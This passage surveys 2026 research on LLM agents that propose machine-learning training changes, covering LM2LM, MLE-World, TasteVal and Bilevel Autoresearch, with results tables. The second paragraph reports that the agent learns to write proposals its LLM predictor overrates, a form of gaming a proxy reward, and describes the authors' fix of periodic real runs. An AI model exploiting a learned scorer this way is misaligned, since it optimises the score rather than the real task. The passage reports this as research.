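### Training on predicted results

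Reinforcement learning needs far more results than most groups have the compute to produce. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that scoring 25,600 proposals with real training runs would take over 1.1 million GPU-hours for one model with 486 million parameters. Their system, LM2LM, instead scores most proposals with a second LLM, which reads the records of real experiments and predicts how much each proposal will improve the model. The agent that writes the proposals learns from those predictions. The second LLM works much like a surrogate, except that its predictions are used to train the agent instead of to choose the next run.

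Such predictions become less reliable as training goes on. The agent learns to write proposals that the predictor overrates, and these look less and less like those in the records. When Lin and colleagues kept the records fixed, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. They avoided most of this decline by regularly running some of the agent's highest-rated proposals and adding the real results to the records.

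They then tested the agent, based on Qwen3.8-27B, with real training runs on tasks it hadn't trained on. For ordinary language models, its proposals improved the starting recipe by 0.0171 bits per byte on average. GPT-6-sol's proposals improved it by 0.0065, and by 0.0062 when the model could read 300 experimental records. Without the agent's training, the Qwen model's proposals made the recipe worse by 0.0079.

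The trained agent is less dependable than its averages suggest. In direct comparisons, it beat GPT-6-sol with the records only 52% of the time, and 39% of its proposals made results worse, compared with 30% for GPT-6-sol. Its advantage comes mainly from larger gains when its proposals succeed. The frequent failures may be acceptable in a plain loop, which discards them, if a run doesn't take too long.

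Specialised training can also make a small model a good predictor. *MLE-World* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the outcomes of 497,056 machine-learning programs. The trained model predicted the outcomes of new programs better than two much larger models without this training. It caught every syntax error but was weakest at predicting timeouts, because that requires estimating run time from the amount of data and the size of the model the program uses. A predictor like this works directly on code, so nobody has to list features first. Even one that predicted only crashes could save the plain loop some runs.

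General models are also getting better at predicting experiment scores. *TasteVal* (2026) tested several and compared their errors with the error from repeating the previous score and with the unavoidable error from seed noise, measured by running 24 experiments nine times each. Models have closed half the gap between those two errors. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031. A surrogate could do little to improve the scores predicted by such a model, but an acquisition function would still require estimates of their uncertainty.

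### An outer agent that rewrites the search rules

Qu and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Autoresearch*, tried to improve the loop around the agent rather than the agent's knowledge. In the inner loop, a version of autoresearch, the agent proposes new values for the settings in `train.py`, with the network's depth and proportions fixed. After every five experiments, an outer agent can freeze settings that haven't helped and suggest others. After every ten, it can also read the inner loop's code, look for a weakness and write a new search rule in Python. The system adds the rule if the code loads and otherwise restores the old version. Qu and Lu used the same DeepSeek model for every role.

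They compared four versions, each with three repeats of 30 experiments on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. The starting program scored between 1.094 and 1.114.

| Version | Change in val_bpb, three repeats | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A: inner loop only | −0.009, −0.008, −0.011 | −0.009 |
| B: with advice on settings | 0.000, −0.010, −0.009 | −0.006 |
| C: with advice and new search rules | −0.065, −0.011, −0.058 | −0.045 |
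| D: with new search rules only | −0.001, −0.063, −0.039 | −0.034 |

Qu and Lu report a fivefold improvement from version A to version C. Nearly all of it came from discovering that a smaller batch size works much better on this card because more updates fit into five minutes. The inner loop alone always tried a larger batch first, which failed. It then made two small improvements and kept proposing the same changes, with up to 22 rejections in a row. In version B, the outer agent made this worse by freezing the batch size after the failed increase.

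In version C, one new rule banned recently tried values and another made the agent vary settings it had been ignoring. Both could plausibly have pushed it towards smaller batches, and in version C only the two repeats with these rules found them. But two repeats of version D also found smaller batches, and Qu and Lu acknowledge that none of the rules written for version D was successfully used. Those two repeats therefore ran, in effect, the plain inner loop.

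The discovery occurred in two of the three repeats with working rules and in two of the nine without them. If the rules had no effect, a split at least this favourable to version C would occur by chance about 24% of the time. Qu and Lu say that a reliable comparison needs at least ten repeats per version.

One of the rules the outer agent wrote for version C was a Gaussian process, but it never ran because the machine lacked the required software library. A surrogate might have helped here, since a failed increase in batch size is little evidence about a large decrease, and a Gaussian process's estimate for the decrease would have stayed uncertain. Total batch size is one of the 14 settings Ferreira and colleagues tuned with TPE and CMA-ES, and both methods routinely try values on either side of the starting point.
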